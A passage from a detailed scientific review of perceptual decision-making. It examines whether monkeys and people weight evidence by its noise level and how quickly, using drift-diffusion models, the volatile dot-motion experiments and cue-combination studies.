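The model can't narrow this range because, as Bitzer and Kiebel acknowledge, it assumes a constant drift throughout the trial, so it can't show the brain adapting. Taken literally, the fitted observer uses the final value of r from the first instant, without taking any time to estimate it. If the estimate developed gradually and only the noise differed between coherences, the average running total would at first climb at the same speed at every coherence, and the speeds would separate later.

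The recordings could have provided a tighter limit. Churchland and colleagues found that the variance of the firing rates stayed low until about 190 milliseconds after the motion began, then rose as responses to different displays diverged. The slopes that depended on coherence were measured over the next 130 milliseconds. If the brain was adjusting its weights, it had already done much of this by then, although earlier visual areas might have started during the first 190 milliseconds.

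But we would also expect slopes to differ this early in a brain that makes no adjustment, provided that higher coherence raises the mean of the readings.

### If coherence changes the mean

Suppose the mean reading m is proportional to coherence and the noise s does not change with coherence. If an observer gives every reading the same weight w, the running total has drift wm and diffusion ws. The drift is then proportional to coherence and the diffusion is constant, as in the standard drift-diffusion model, and the observer does not need to estimate reliability.

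The next table shows how well this works by comparing the monkeys with two observers who each use a constant weight and bound. The first has a diffusion of 1, a bound of 0.66 and a drift of 0.125 times the coherence in per cent. The second faces readings that differ only in their noise. Its noise levels are chosen to match the monkeys' accuracy at each coherence, and its bound to match their average decision time across the five coherences.

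| Coherence | Monkeys | Constant weight, mean changes | Constant weight, noise changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 63%, 413 ms | 63%, 426 ms | 63%, 147 ms |
| 6.4% | 76%, 390 ms | 74%, 399 ms | 76%, 293 ms |
| 9% | 79%, 380 ms | 82%, 370 ms | 79%, 327 ms |
| 12% | 89%, 335 ms | 88%, 333 ms | 89%, 440 ms |
| 25.6% | 99%, 240 ms | 99%, 200 ms | 99%, 552 ms |

With only two adjustable numbers, the observer in the third column comes within 3 percentage points of every accuracy and within 13 milliseconds of every decision time except the last. Churchland and colleagues fitted a model of this type to their own data. It used one constant to convert coherence into mean evidence and one noise level for all coherences, and it took the bound and the urgency signal from neural recordings. They report that it accounted adequately for accuracy and reaction time.

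Shadlen and colleagues' view therefore fits the results that Bitzer and Kiebel use against it. The two sides give different meanings to the same rising drift:

| From 3.2% to 25.6% coherence | If only the noise changes | If only the mean changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the readings | Constant | Rises 7.5-fold |
| Noise variance | Falls 56-fold | Constant |
| Weight that the observer uses | Rises 7.5-fold | Constant |
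| Weight if the observer knew the coherence | Rises 56-fold | Rises 7.5-fold |

### Why Bitzer and Kiebel chose the noise

Bitzer and Kiebel knew about the alternative because they had helped to derive it. In *Perceptual decision making*, Bitzer, Park and colleagues (2014) showed how to translate the drift-diffusion model into a Bayesian one. The Bayesian model has seven parameters and the drift-diffusion model has three, so the translation requires extra assumptions, and they give two sets. The first set fixes the noise and lets the means vary. Under these assumptions, if the diffusion doesn't change, neither does the mean the observer expects, so the observer makes the same assumptions on every trial. The second set fixes the means at +1 and −1 and lets the true noise and the assumed noise vary.

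In 2014 they preferred to fix the means for a practical reason. This let them explain differences in behaviour by noise and uncertainty alone, and use the same mechanism for stimuli whose features change over time. Their data came from people judging whether a noisy picture showed a face or a car. A noisy picture of a face still shows a face, so a fixed mean is a more natural assumption there than in the dot-motion task.

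That paper also illustrates how little can be inferred from behaviour about the noise a person assumes. In one condition, where the true standard deviation was 18.1, the assumed standard deviation came out at 28.6 when Bitzer and colleagues supposed that people stopped at 70% certainty, and at 12.3 when they supposed 99%. The predicted choices and response times were the same in both cases.

Bitzer and Kiebel's 2015 argument depends on this choice. They defend it by saying that a model with constant noise is far removed from basic assumptions about the dots, because the noise in the display clearly depends on coherence. They illustrate this with histograms of the directions in which dots move from one video frame to the next. At 3.2% coherence the histograms look very different from frame to frame, while at 25.6% the true direction increasingly dominates and the histograms vary less.

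The display becomes more orderly as coherence rises, but this doesn't justify keeping the mean fixed. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of n dots moves in the true direction with probability c, the coherence, and otherwise moves left or right at random. If a dot counts as +1 when it moves in the true direction and −1 when it moves the other way, the average over the dots has mean c and variance (1 − c²)/n. Going from 3.2% to 25.6% coherence then raises the mean eightfold and reduces the variance by 6%, whereas Bitzer and Kiebel's model requires a 56-fold reduction in variance.

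Noise in the brain makes a 56-fold reduction in variance even less plausible. If this internal noise doesn't depend on the display, it remains even when the dots are perfectly orderly, so the total variance could fall that much only if internal noise made up less than 2% of it at the lowest coherence.

Their own definition of evidence also implies that the mean changes with coherence. They suggest that the brain computes evidence by estimating the proportion of motion towards each side, and they say this proportion tends to be lower for the correct side when coherence is low. The equations leave this out by fixing the means at +1 and −1.

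In the experiments, some dots move in exactly the same direction and the rest move in any direction. A conference reviewer of Bitzer and Kiebel raised the related problem that the equations describe a different display, in which all the dots' directions follow a bell-shaped distribution around the true direction and the experimenter varies its width. Even in that display, the average movement towards the correct side would shrink as the directions spread out. The mean would stay fixed only if the brain read out something like the average angle.

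Neural recordings also support the view that coherence changes the mean of the evidence. Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, estimated the momentary evidence from neurons in two motion-sensitive areas of the monkey's visual cortex. Its mean rose with coherence, and its variance rose slightly. Higher coherence therefore makes the evidence more reliable by strengthening the signal, and the monkeys could behave as they do on the dot-motion task without estimating the noise.

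### What remains of the argument

Bitzer and Kiebel's formal result still holds. When an observer accumulates LLRs, the drift and diffusion depend on both the readings and the observer's assumptions about them. So we can't tell from a fitted drift alone whether the stimulus became stronger or the observer gave it more weight. They say this contribution would stand even if their conclusion about the brain were wrong. But their stronger claim, that the standard model relies on coherence-dependent estimates of reliability, is true only if the means are fixed.

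The claim about timing also holds conditionally. Suppose that an experimenter changes only the noise, without warning, and that people or animals take longer to decide when there is more of it. They can't be using the same weight and bound on every trial, because more noise would then make them decide faster. They must have changed at least one of them before deciding, so the decision time is an upper limit on the time they needed to detect the noise.

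The 2008 dot-motion data don't meet this condition, because coherence changes the mean. *A Bayesian Reformulation of the Extended Drift-Diffusion Model in Perceptual Decision Making* (Fard, Park and colleagues, 2017), from the same group, extends the Bayesian model by letting two of its parameters vary from trial to trial, but it isn't a reply to this objection. Zylberberg and colleagues came closer to the required test by making the dots' motion fluctuate more while leaving its average strength unchanged.

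## What happens when only the noise in the evidence is increased?

Zylberberg and colleagues mixed two kinds of dot-motion trials in random order. In low-volatility trials, the coherence stayed the same throughout, as in an ordinary dot-motion display. In high-volatility trials, they redrew it on every video frame, 75 times a second, from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed mean and a standard deviation of 25.6 percentage points. When the mean was 12.8%, the coherence was negative on about three frames in ten, so the dots that moved together briefly went the wrong way. The researchers gave the subjects no cue to distinguish the two kinds of trials and never mentioned that there were two.

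As explained earlier, a viewer who always uses the same weight and bound should decide faster on the noisier trials. A viewer who estimates the noise, as Deneve proposed, should require a larger raw total on those trials before answering and be less confident in any given total. Because the noise level is constant within each trial, the experiment tests whether the bound and confidence depend on the noise, but not whether viewers reweight evidence when the noise changes mid-trial.

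### Checking that only the noise changed

Other researchers had tried to add noise directly to the brain. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex made people less accurate but more confident. Zylberberg and colleagues point out that the extra noise in such experiments was inferred from behaviour, and they wanted to measure it separately.

The researchers first passed the displays from 66,805 trials through a standard motion filter, which imitates how the visual system blurs images over time. High volatility increased the variance of the motion signal, mostly when the motion was weak, but did not change its average at any coherence.

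The researchers then recorded from 26 single neurons and 21 small clusters of neurons in a monkey's middle temporal area (MT) and the neighbouring medial superior temporal area (MST), counting spikes between 100 and 200 milliseconds after the motion began. Volatility increased the variance of the counts. It also slightly increased the average count at low coherence, because these neurons raise their firing rate more for motion in their preferred direction than they lower it for motion in the opposite direction. This increase largely cancels if the decision depends on the difference in firing between neurons that prefer opposite directions, as the researchers assume.

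They did not record many neurons at the same time, so they had to calculate the variance of this difference from assumed correlations. They set the correlation between neurons with the same preference at 0.2 and tried three values, from 0 to −1, for the correlation between opposing groups. The variance rose with volatility in all three cases.

### Faster and more confident

Three people and two monkeys took part in three tasks.

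| Task | Subjects | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Answer when ready | Three people | 6,631 |
| Answer when ready | Monkey W | 14,137 |
| Choose a direction or take a sure reward | Monkey D | 65,751 |
| Choose a direction and rate confidence | The same three people | 5,746 |

When subjects could answer at any time, all four responded faster on high-volatility trials, especially when the motion was weak. None of them became reliably less accurate, but the researchers found a small drop in accuracy when they pooled the data from all subjects and tasks.

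Monkey D watched displays lasting between 0.1 and 0.93 seconds. On half the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Choosing it guaranteed about 55% of the juice given for a correct answer. The monkey chose it more often after weak or brief motion, and was more accurate when it declined this option than on trials without it, so declining is a reasonable sign of confidence. The monkey declined more often when volatility was high, again mostly with weak motion.

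The people saw each display for 200 milliseconds and then looked at a point on one of two arcs. The arc showed their answer, and the height of the point showed their confidence, from guessing to certainty. They too reported more confidence on the noisier trials.

A single diffusion model accounts for these results. For the task with free response times, Zylberberg and colleagues let only the variance of the evidence differ between the two kinds of trial. In their fits, the variance at 0% coherence increased by 10% to 47%, depending on the subject. With no net motion, the mean time to reach a constant bound is inversely proportional to the variance, so these increases would shorten the average decision by 9% to 32%. With strong motion, the drift carries the total to the bound, so the noise has little effect on decision time. Accuracy changes little because volatility adds the most noise to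 trials on which subjects are already close to guessing.

### Why extra noise makes a viewer more confident

A viewer who doesn't allow for the noise takes a large total as a sign of strong motion. Extra noise makes large totals in either direction more common, so such a viewer will be more confident on average.

Monkey D's fitted parameters show how large the effect could be. In the fit, the extra variance is 56% at 0% coherence, and the monkey turns down the sure reward when its confidence exceeds 63%. This example assumes a display of 0.34 seconds, about the average in this task, coherences of 0, 3.2, 6.4, 12.8, 25.6 and 51.2%, and the same extra variance at every coherence. On an ordinary trial, a raw total of 0.37 in either direction is enough for 63% confidence. With the extra noise, the total has to reach 0.49. The table shows how often the monkey would turn down the sure reward if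 it ignored the extra noise and if it allowed for it.

| Coherence | Ordinary display | Noisier display, noise ignored | Noisier display, noise allowed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 61% | 50% |
| 12.8% | 63% | 67% | 58% |
| 25.6% | 83% | 81% | 74% |

Ignoring the added noise makes a monkey more confident when the motion is weak and changes its confidence little when the motion is stronger, which matches what the researchers found. If the monkey allowed for the noise, it would be less confident at all three coherences, though only slightly at 0%.

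The prediction for weak motion depends on the details of the model. In their reply to reviewers, Zylberberg and colleagues note that their fitted model of a monkey that knows the volatility still predicts somewhat more betting on noisy trials when the motion is weak. They observed a larger increase than this model could explain, so the case against the model depends on the size of the effect as well as its direction.

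The subjects' fast responses on noisier trials don't show that they ignored the noise, because an observer who takes it into account can also respond faster. In an appendix, the researchers calculated the best policy for an observer who knows the noise level and wants the most reward per unit time. In one example, every trial has 10% coherence and the noisier trials have 44% more variance. The best bound on the raw total is slightly higher on the noisier trials, but the observer still reaches it sooner on average. This is consistent with the earlier result that the best policy can give faster decisions when the evidence is poor. With the experiment's full range of coherences, responses to weak motion were again slightly faster. In every example, however, the observer was less confident on the noisier trials, so the subjects' confidence is hard to explain unless they ignored the noise.

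### Did the monkey learn the noise level during the trial?

Zylberberg and colleagues tested this by fitting several models to monkey D's choices and bets. In the simplest model, the monkey converts the running total and the viewing time into confidence the same way on every trial. In the others, it uses some knowledge of the volatility. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower BIC is better.

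| Model of the monkey | BIC compared with the simplest model |
|---|---|
| Knows the volatility from the start | 252 higher |
| Knows the volatility and uses two bounds | 127 higher |
| Identifies the volatility gradually | 7 higher |

The first alternative has as many parameters as the simplest model, so its poor score comes entirely from a worse fit.

The gradual model addresses the question of timing most directly. It mixes two conversions, one that ignores the volatility and one that is correct for the current trial. After t seconds, the correct conversion has a weight of

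1 − exp(−t/τ),

where the data determine τ. If the monkey identified the noise within a few hundred milliseconds, τ would be about that long. The best fit was 79 seconds, which gives the correct conversion a weight of about 1% after one second. Even the longest display was slightly shorter than that, so this model is almost the same as the simplest one.

The evidence about bounds in the other task is weaker. When the researchers allowed each subject a separate bound for noisy trials, the BIC rose by 29 points for monkey W and by 8, 27 and 12 points for the three people. Setting the two bounds equal gives the simpler model, so the best fit with separate bounds can't be worse. If each trial counts as one observation, the extra parameter can raise the BIC by at most the logarithm of the number of trials, which is about 10 for the monkey and 8 for each person. Three of the four increases exceed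 this limit, so the fitting procedure probably missed the best bounds for those subjects. The fitted bound was higher on noisy trials for two subjects and lower for the other two.

The neural recordings provide another check, though Zylberberg and colleagues caution that the data set was small. If monkey D had gradually recognised ordinary trials as reliable, late evidence should have counted for more on those trials. They looked at how random fluctuations in the activity of MT and MST neurons related to the monkey's choice, and found that this relationship had a similar time course on both kinds of trial.

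### Could the monkey have detected the extra noise?

The display contained enough information to identify the volatility. The researchers trained a simple statistical classifier on the average and spread of the motion signal in each trial, together with the display's duration, and report that it was 90% accurate.

That figure, 0.895, is the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve. It means that if we pick one noisy trial and one ordinary trial at random, the classifier gives the noisy one the higher score about 90% of the time. Labelling single trials is harder, and the classifier would label about 81% of them correctly if the scores for the two kinds of trial follow bell curves of equal width.

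The classifier also worked from the display itself, whereas the monkey has to judge the display through the noise in its own neurons. With 56% more variance and an independent sample every 20 milliseconds, the √(2/n) rule implies that an ideal observer of the neural signal could label roughly 74% of average-length trials correctly at 0% coherence, or 68% with a sample every 40 milliseconds. Either rate would justify much more than a 1% weight, so lack of information is not enough to explain the monkey's behaviour.

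A better explanation may be that the monkey had little to gain from accounting for the noise. In the example above, ignoring the noise changes the bet only when the raw total is between 0.37 and 0.49. In that range, the monkey's true chance of being right on a noisy trial is between 60% and 63%, so betting is only slightly worse than taking the sure reward. Averaged over coherences, the monkey loses about a thousandth of a full reward per noisy trial by ignoring the noise. Monkey D had also completed more than 100,000 trials with ordinary displays before the volatile ones appeared.

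Zylberberg and colleagues describe the change in the display as subtle, but they don't doubt that trained subjects could pick out the more volatile of two displays. They don't call the behaviour suboptimal, because they don't know the best policy for the exact tasks they used or how much time and effort estimating the volatility would take. They think mixing only very easy and very hard trials would give subjects a stronger reason to judge the difficulty as they go. One reviewer asked what would happen if each kind of trial were run on separate days or weeks, and they replied that they didn't know.

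Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, also argue that such behaviour need not reflect faulty reasoning. Their observer, which they describe as having incomplete knowledge of the environment, applies Bayes' rule correctly but uses one noise variance, learned from experience, on every trial. This produces higher confidence and lower accuracy when the evidence is more variable. Their account still agrees with the simplest model above on timing, since neither observer updates its estimate of the noise during the trial.

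### Misjudging the scatter of tilted bars

Extra scatter can raise confidence even when the scatter is plainly visible. In *Variance misperception explains illusions of confidence in simple perceptual decisions*, Zylberberg, Roelfsema and Sigman (2014) showed six people 60 tilted bars for 0.3 seconds and asked whether the bars' average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise from vertical. The tilts were spread evenly over a range of 11, 22.5 or 45 degrees, and the range changed unpredictably from trial to trial. Each person did 1,800 trials and rated their confidence as high or low.

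More scatter made people less sensitive to the average tilt but more confident. To measure how far they allowed for it, the researchers first estimated each person's internal noise from the errors at each level of scatter. Averaged over people, the standard deviation of this noise was 0.045, 0.072 and 0.11 radians. They then supposed that the person's confidence was based on a noise level of

w × (actual noise) + (1 − w) × (average noise over all trials).

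A person with w = 1 fully allows for the noise, and a person with w = 0 ignores the differences between trials. The fitted values of w ranged from 0.57 to 0.9 and averaged 0.74. A person with the average value would underestimate the noise by 8% on the most scattered displays and overestimate it by 18% on the least scattered ones. These modest errors were enough to reverse the proper relationship between scatter and confidence.

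In a second experiment, 25 people each did 432 trials and rated their confidence on a continuous scale. They earned the most points when their confidence matched their accuracy. The effect was smaller but did not disappear.

These people came much closer to allowing for the noise than monkey D did, although they had only 0.3 seconds. One likely reason is that 60 bars provide many samples at once. A person who could use all of them would measure the variance of the tilts to within about 12%. The dots' volatility showed only in their fluctuations over time. The levels of scatter also differed much more than the levels of volatility did, with the variance of the tilts quadrupling at each step.

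### Noise blindness

People who notice that a display is variable don't necessarily become more cautious. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments in which 128 people judged the average tilt of eight striped patches, shown for 150 milliseconds. The researchers made the task harder either by lowering the contrast, so that each patch was difficult to see, or by widening the range of tilts. They chose the settings so that each change reduced accuracy by about 12%.

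On some trials, a cue indicated that one answer had a 75% chance of being correct. People should rely on such a cue more when the visual evidence is poor. They did so when the contrast was low, but when the tilts were varied, they relied on it less than they did on the easiest trials. They were also more confident with varied tilts than with low contrast, although they made just as many errors. In a third experiment, people could skip the judgement and be marked correct with 75% probability. They did this less often with varied tilts than with low contrast.

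Herce Castañón and colleagues compared three models. In the first, the observer knows every source of noise. In the second, the observer can't tell how varied the tilts are on a given trial but knows how variability affects performance on average. In the third, the observer doesn't know that variability impairs performance. The third model fitted best, with an average BIC per person 33 points lower than the first model's and 20 points lower than the second's.

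In a fourth experiment, people reported whether the tilts had been varied or whether the contrast had been high. They were right about the variability 76% of the time, but even on those trials they relied on the cue less than at low contrast. When the variability stayed constant for a whole block of trials, they still didn't rely on the cue more for varied tilts than for uniform ones. A lack of time to measure the variability therefore can't explain their mistake.

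Volatile dots can mislead even a perfect observer, but varied tilts would not reduce the accuracy of someone who averaged them perfectly, because the correct answer depended on the average of the eight tilts on the screen. Herce Castañón and colleagues attribute the errors to noise that arises in the viewer's own mind when combining conflicting items, a limitation people were unaware of. People also took longer over varied tilts, while extra volatility in the dots made them answer faster. In a diffusion model, the varied tilts acted like a weaker signal, reducing the drift and leaving the bound unchanged.

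*Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* offers another explanation for the results on the cue. If some displays increase both the strength of the internal signal and its variance, moving the dividing line between the two answers by a fixed amount changes fewer choices. For example, a shift of half a unit raises the probability of one answer from 50% to 69% if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but only to 60% if the standard deviation is 2. The viewer would then seem to neglect the cue despite shifting the line as usual. But if signal and noise both double, the best shift also doubles, so a viewer who keeps the shift fixed is still failing to allow for the noise, though not necessarily because they are blind to mental noise.

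### Experiments in which variability lowered confidence

Other experiments on visual averaging have found the opposite. In *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence*, 20 people judged the average colour of an array and were less confident when its colours varied more. Spence, Dux and Arnold (2016), in *Signal Variability Undermines Confidence in Visual Perception*, used displays of many orientations, spread over ranges from ±6 to ±24 degrees around the average. They adjusted the task so that people were right about 70% of the time at every range, and found that wider ranges lowered confidence. This contradicts the result with 60 bars, and it is hard to say why because the two tasks are very similar.

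Confidence can drop without an estimate of the noise. Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025), in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, reanalysed nine data sets in which 176 people judged whether eight coloured shapes were red or blue on average, over 82,118 trials. Confidence depended most on the shapes that conflicted with the answer. In their model, people are especially sensitive to colours near the boundary between red and blue, where the conflicting shapes tend to lie. More varied colours put more shapes on the wrong side of the boundary, which could make people less confident even if they never judged how varied the colours were. The data don't retest the volatility result, because the colours varied between shapes seen together, not over time.

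People also differ in how variability affects their confidence. *Weighting Mean and Variability during Confidence Judgments* compared pairs of stimuli that were equally difficult but differed in variability. Some people were more confident about the more variable stimulus and others about the less variable one, so the group showed no overall bias. Each person's preference was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.69 between two sessions. The average result of a small experiment, like the one in which three people and two monkeys watched the volatile dots, could therefore depend partly on who took part.

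## When do people and animals weight evidence by its reliability, and how fast?

In many experiments, people and animals give unreliable evidence less weight. However, monkey D, which bet on its answers to volatile dot displays, behaved almost as if it never noticed the extra noise. The difference may depend on how observers detect unreliability. They can see at once that a picture is blurred or faint, but they can detect the noise in a fluctuating signal only by comparing readings from different moments. If this is the reason, observers should use reliability quickly when they can see it at a glance, and slowly or not at all when they have to infer it from changes over time.

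An experiment can put an upper limit on how long observers take to estimate reliability only if they couldn't know the reliability beforehand. Many of the clearest examples of weighting meet this condition only partly or not at all.

### Combining sight and balance

People judge which way they are moving from optic flow, the pattern of motion across the visual field, and from the vestibular organs of the inner ear, which sense acceleration. Fetsch, Turner and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Reweighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues during Self-Motion Perception*, took up this task because the reliability of such signals can change rapidly and unpredictably. The best estimate of heading is an average of the two signals in which vision has the weight

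w = r_vis / (r_vis + r_vest),

where r is the reliability of each signal, or one divided by its noise variance. If the variance is 1 for vision and 4 for balance, vision should get 80% of the weight. If the visual variance rises to 4, its share should fall to 50%. An experimenter can measure the weight by making the two signals disagree slightly. With a disagreement of 4 degrees, the ideal answer lies 3.2 degrees from the vestibular heading in the first case and 2 degrees in the second.

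This task tests weighting more directly than the dot-motion task, because no choice of bound can correct a wrong balance between two sources.

In *Neural correlates of reliability-based cue weighting during multisensory integration* (2012), monkeys judged their heading while the reliability of the cues varied at random, and they gave more weight to the more reliable cue. People also weighted cues by reliability when they judged how far they had moved sideways, with optic flow at 20, 60 or 100% coherence (*Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation*). When reliability varies at random, observers have to judge it from the current display. If they must also watch the whole display before answering, that judgement could take as long as the display lasts.

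### Choosing a heading as soon as one is ready

In *Optimal multisensory decision-making in a reaction-time task* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2014), seven people sat on a motion platform in front of a screen showing a cloud of moving stars. Each trial presented forward motion for up to two seconds, slightly to the left or right of straight ahead, through optic flow from the stars, platform motion or both. People reported the side and could answer at any time. The coherence of the optic flow changed at random between trials.

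At the highest coherence, all but one of the subjects discriminated headings less well with both cues than with vision alone. But they also answered much sooner when the platform moved, so their lower accuracy doesn't show that they failed to combine the cues. Drugowitsch and colleagues therefore fitted a diffusion model to choices and reaction times together. In this model, sensitivity is how strongly the evidence changes with heading, relative to its noise. If an observer weights both cues correctly, the squares of their sensitivities add up, so sensitivities of 3 and 4 combine to 5. The fitted sensitivities agreed almost exactly with this rule.

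At the lowest coherences, where the stars were useless, people did about as well with both cues as with platform motion alone. An observer who weighted the two cues equally would have added visual noise to the vestibular signal and lost half of its information. A small fixed weight on vision would have avoided most of this loss but made too little use of good visual evidence when coherence was high, so people must have changed the weight with the coherence.

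The model assumes that people knew the coherence from the start. Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that people judged it during the slow beginning of each movement, when the coherence was already obvious but the stars gave little information about the heading. The published speed profile is a bell curve that peaks after about one second, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. In the model, visual information arrives in proportion to the square of the speed, and vestibular information in proportion to the square of the acceleration, so only about 1% of the visual information and 6% of the vestibular information arrives in the first half-second. An observer could spend that long judging the coherence and lose almost nothing, so the data don't show that anyone needed less time.

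The results are also evidence that participants changed how they weighted the readings within a trial. An ideal observer gives visual readings more weight when the movement is fast, and vestibular readings more weight when it is accelerating. A model that weighted all moments equally fitted much worse. But every movement had the same time course, and the participants had one or two weeks of training, so they could have learned in advance how much weight to give each moment.

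People also answered faster at higher coherence when the heading was almost straight ahead and the evidence therefore had almost no drift. Drugowitsch and colleagues explain this by supposing that coherent motion makes the sensory neurons fire more, which increases the variance of their summed activity. Giving coherent motion more weight would also increase the variance of the total evidence, so the reaction times with vision alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

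### A category boundary that depends on the noise

Categorisation is another way to test whether an observer knows the noise level. Suppose that tilted lines come from two categories, both centred on vertical. The tilts have a standard deviation of 3 degrees in the narrow category and 12 degrees in the wide one. An observer who reads each tilt with a noise variance of s² should answer "narrow" if the reading is closer to vertical than a boundary b, where

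b² = ln(V/v) / (1/v − 1/V), with v = 9 + s² and V = 144 + s².

The boundary is 5.9 degrees if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and 10.9 degrees if the standard deviation is 8 degrees, because the larger noise can make a nearly vertical line look strongly tilted. A reading of 8 degrees should therefore lead to different answers at the two noise levels, and an observer who always uses the same boundary will have the wrong one in at least one condition.

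Hong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference*, describe evidence from monkeys that classified orientations. Researchers predicted the monkeys' choices better when they included the uncertainty decoded from primary visual cortex activity on each trial than when they used only a best guess at the orientation. This supports the idea that the sensory response to a single picture already contains information about its reliability, as in a probabilistic population code.

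### Weights that the monkeys had already learned

In *A Neural Implementation of Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Kira, Yang and Shadlen, 2015), the reliability of the evidence changed every 250 milliseconds. Two monkeys watched a series of shapes and looked at one of two targets when they were ready. Only one target gave a reward on each trial. Four of the eight shapes appeared more often when the first target was correct, and the other four appeared more often when the second was. Each shape therefore had a fixed log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which the monkeys had learned during training.

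A decision based on a single shape would have been right only 63% of the time, even with perfect knowledge of these values. The two monkeys used 5.7 and 2.4 shapes on average and were right on 85% and 80% of trials. The influence of each shape on their choices closely followed its LLR, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.93. The total LLR at the moment of decision was about the same whether they had used few shapes or many, as Wald's rule requires.

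Kira and colleagues recorded from 67 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area of two monkeys. In one monkey, the firing rates began to reflect the LLR of the first shape 200 milliseconds after it appeared, and in the other, after 130 milliseconds. A brain can therefore assign a new weight to every piece of evidence within a fifth of a second and add up the results. The monkeys didn't have to estimate noise, because they could tell which value to use from the shape itself. Since animals can evidently apply a weight, any that fail to weight evidence in other tasks probably have trouble finding the right one.

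People don't always make full use of reliability, even when an experimenter tells them how reliable each source is. A source that is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time, because the listener can believe the opposite of what it says. But in one comparison in *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, people answered correctly on 64% of trials when some sources were reliably right and on 58% when some were reliably wrong.

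### A weak reading and a noisy source

Observers can also recognise poor evidence without estimating the noise. In *Evaluation of Objective Uncertainty in the Visual System*, Barthelmé and Mamassian (2009) showed people two noisy pictures, each of a striped patch tilted left or right. People first chose the picture they felt surer about, then reported the patch's tilt. Both pictures had the same contrast and noise level, but by chance the noise pattern hid the stripes better in one of them.

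To test whether people picked the clearer of two pictures, Barthelmé and Mamassian sometimes replaced the second with a mirror image of the first. The mirror image looked different but was equally ambiguous, so choosing between the two couldn't improve accuracy. People were more accurate when the pictures differed in ambiguity. In a second experiment, people chose the clearer picture more often when the difference in ambiguity was larger, and a third experiment with letters gave the same result.

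These people judged uncertainty from a still picture, without forewarning, but they didn't need to know how noisy the pictures were. At a fixed noise level, the LLR of a reading is proportional to the reading itself, so an observer can find the clearer picture by choosing the one that more strongly resembles either answer.

The same is true of an experiment in which people seemed to discard part of the evidence. Thirty people saw a series of marbles, each for 83 milliseconds, and said after each one whether it came from a bag of mostly light or mostly dark marbles. The bag changed now and then without warning. Each marble had light and dark patches, and the researchers adjusted the mixture so that people misjudged one marble in five. People named the right bag 77% of the time, compared with 87% for an ideal observer who made the same visual errors.

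Of five strategies compared, the one that best explained people's choices was to change their belief about the bag only if a marble looked clearly light or clearly dark. Under this strategy, they ignored about a third of the marbles. In a second experiment with 30 other people, the fitted model discarded 33% of the marbles that were hardest to judge and 14% of the easiest.

An ideal observer who knows the noise level also gives an unclear marble little weight, because its reading is close to zero. Ignoring the marble is cruder, but it makes sense if every change of belief adds errors. The marble results show that people can screen evidence after seeing it for less than a tenth of a second, but not that they measured how noisy their view was, since the strategy uses the same threshold for every marble.

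### Measuring scatter over a few seconds

Saunders and Vijayakumar (2012), in *Continuous Evolution of Statistical Estimators for Optimal Decision-Making*, had people report their uncertainty while the evidence was still arriving. People saw 15 clouds of dots, one after another, for 250 milliseconds each, at different places along a line on their left forearm. They had to catch the average position in a "net" between the thumb and forefinger of their right hand. They could widen the net when they were unsure, but the scoring rewarded a width that matched their actual errors. The scatter of the clouds changed at random between trials, among three levels.

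For the first half-second, people held the net equally wide at all three levels of scatter. After that, they held it wider when the scatter was greater. They couldn't have seen any scatter until the second cloud appeared, a quarter of a second in. Allowing for the time it takes to move a hand, they began to respond almost as soon as they could.

However, this early difference is an average over many trials and doesn't imply a good estimate on any one of them. If the average position is unknown, an estimate of the variance has a relative error of 141% after two readings, 82% after four and 38% after all 15. Saunders and Vijayakumar also note that people may have used a simpler rule, such as opening the net to match the range of positions seen so far. They found that people gave all the clouds nearly equal weight when judging the average position, but found no such orderly pattern for the width.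 People also made the net too wide in almost every condition.

The experiment is still the best evidence that people can respond within about a second to noise that appears only over time. It doesn't show that they would use the noise level to weight evidence for a choice. The noise level was constant within each trial, so equal weights were right for estimating the average position.

Fang and Stocker (2026), in *Sequential evidence accumulation adapts to changing levels of evidence reliability*, studied how people use such samples when the noise level stays the same for longer. Participants saw eight positions in succession and estimated the location of the hidden source that had produced them. The researchers varied the scatter of the samples among three levels between blocks of trials, without telling the participants. Participants learned the right answer after each trial and earned a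 bonus for accuracy.

According to a model that balances accuracy against mental effort, people encoded each sample less precisely when the samples were noisier. They also weighted the eight samples more evenly, whereas with less noise they tended to rely more on the last ones. Equal weights were ideal because all eight samples came from the same source with the same noise, so people's weights were closer to ideal when the samples were noisier.

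These adjustments could have taken many trials, because each block gave people repeated samples and feedback at the same noise level. The experiment shows that accumulation adapts to noise within a block of trials, but not whether it can adapt within a fraction of a second.

### How long the brain remembers past noise

If observers estimate noise with a running average, their weights should lag behind a changing noise level. *How long does it take to adjust a weight?* (Ernst, Di Luca and Knill, 2010) measured this lag with a spinning disc slanted in depth. The disc's motion indicated a slant 30 degrees away from the one indicated by the difference between the two eyes' views. Slower rotation made the motion cue less reliable without changing the slant it indicated. The rotation speed rose and fell smoothly over cycles of 5, 10 or 15 seconds while people kept adjusting a probe to match the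 slant they saw.

The disc appeared to rock back and forth, tilting towards the slant given by motion when the rotation was fast. When the cycles were shorter, the rocking became smaller and lagged behind the speed by a larger fraction of the cycle. A running average has both effects. With a memory window of one second and a five-second cycle, it reduces the swings to 62% of their full size and delays them by 0.7 seconds. With a half-second window and the same cycle, it reduces them to 85% and delays them by 0.45 seconds.

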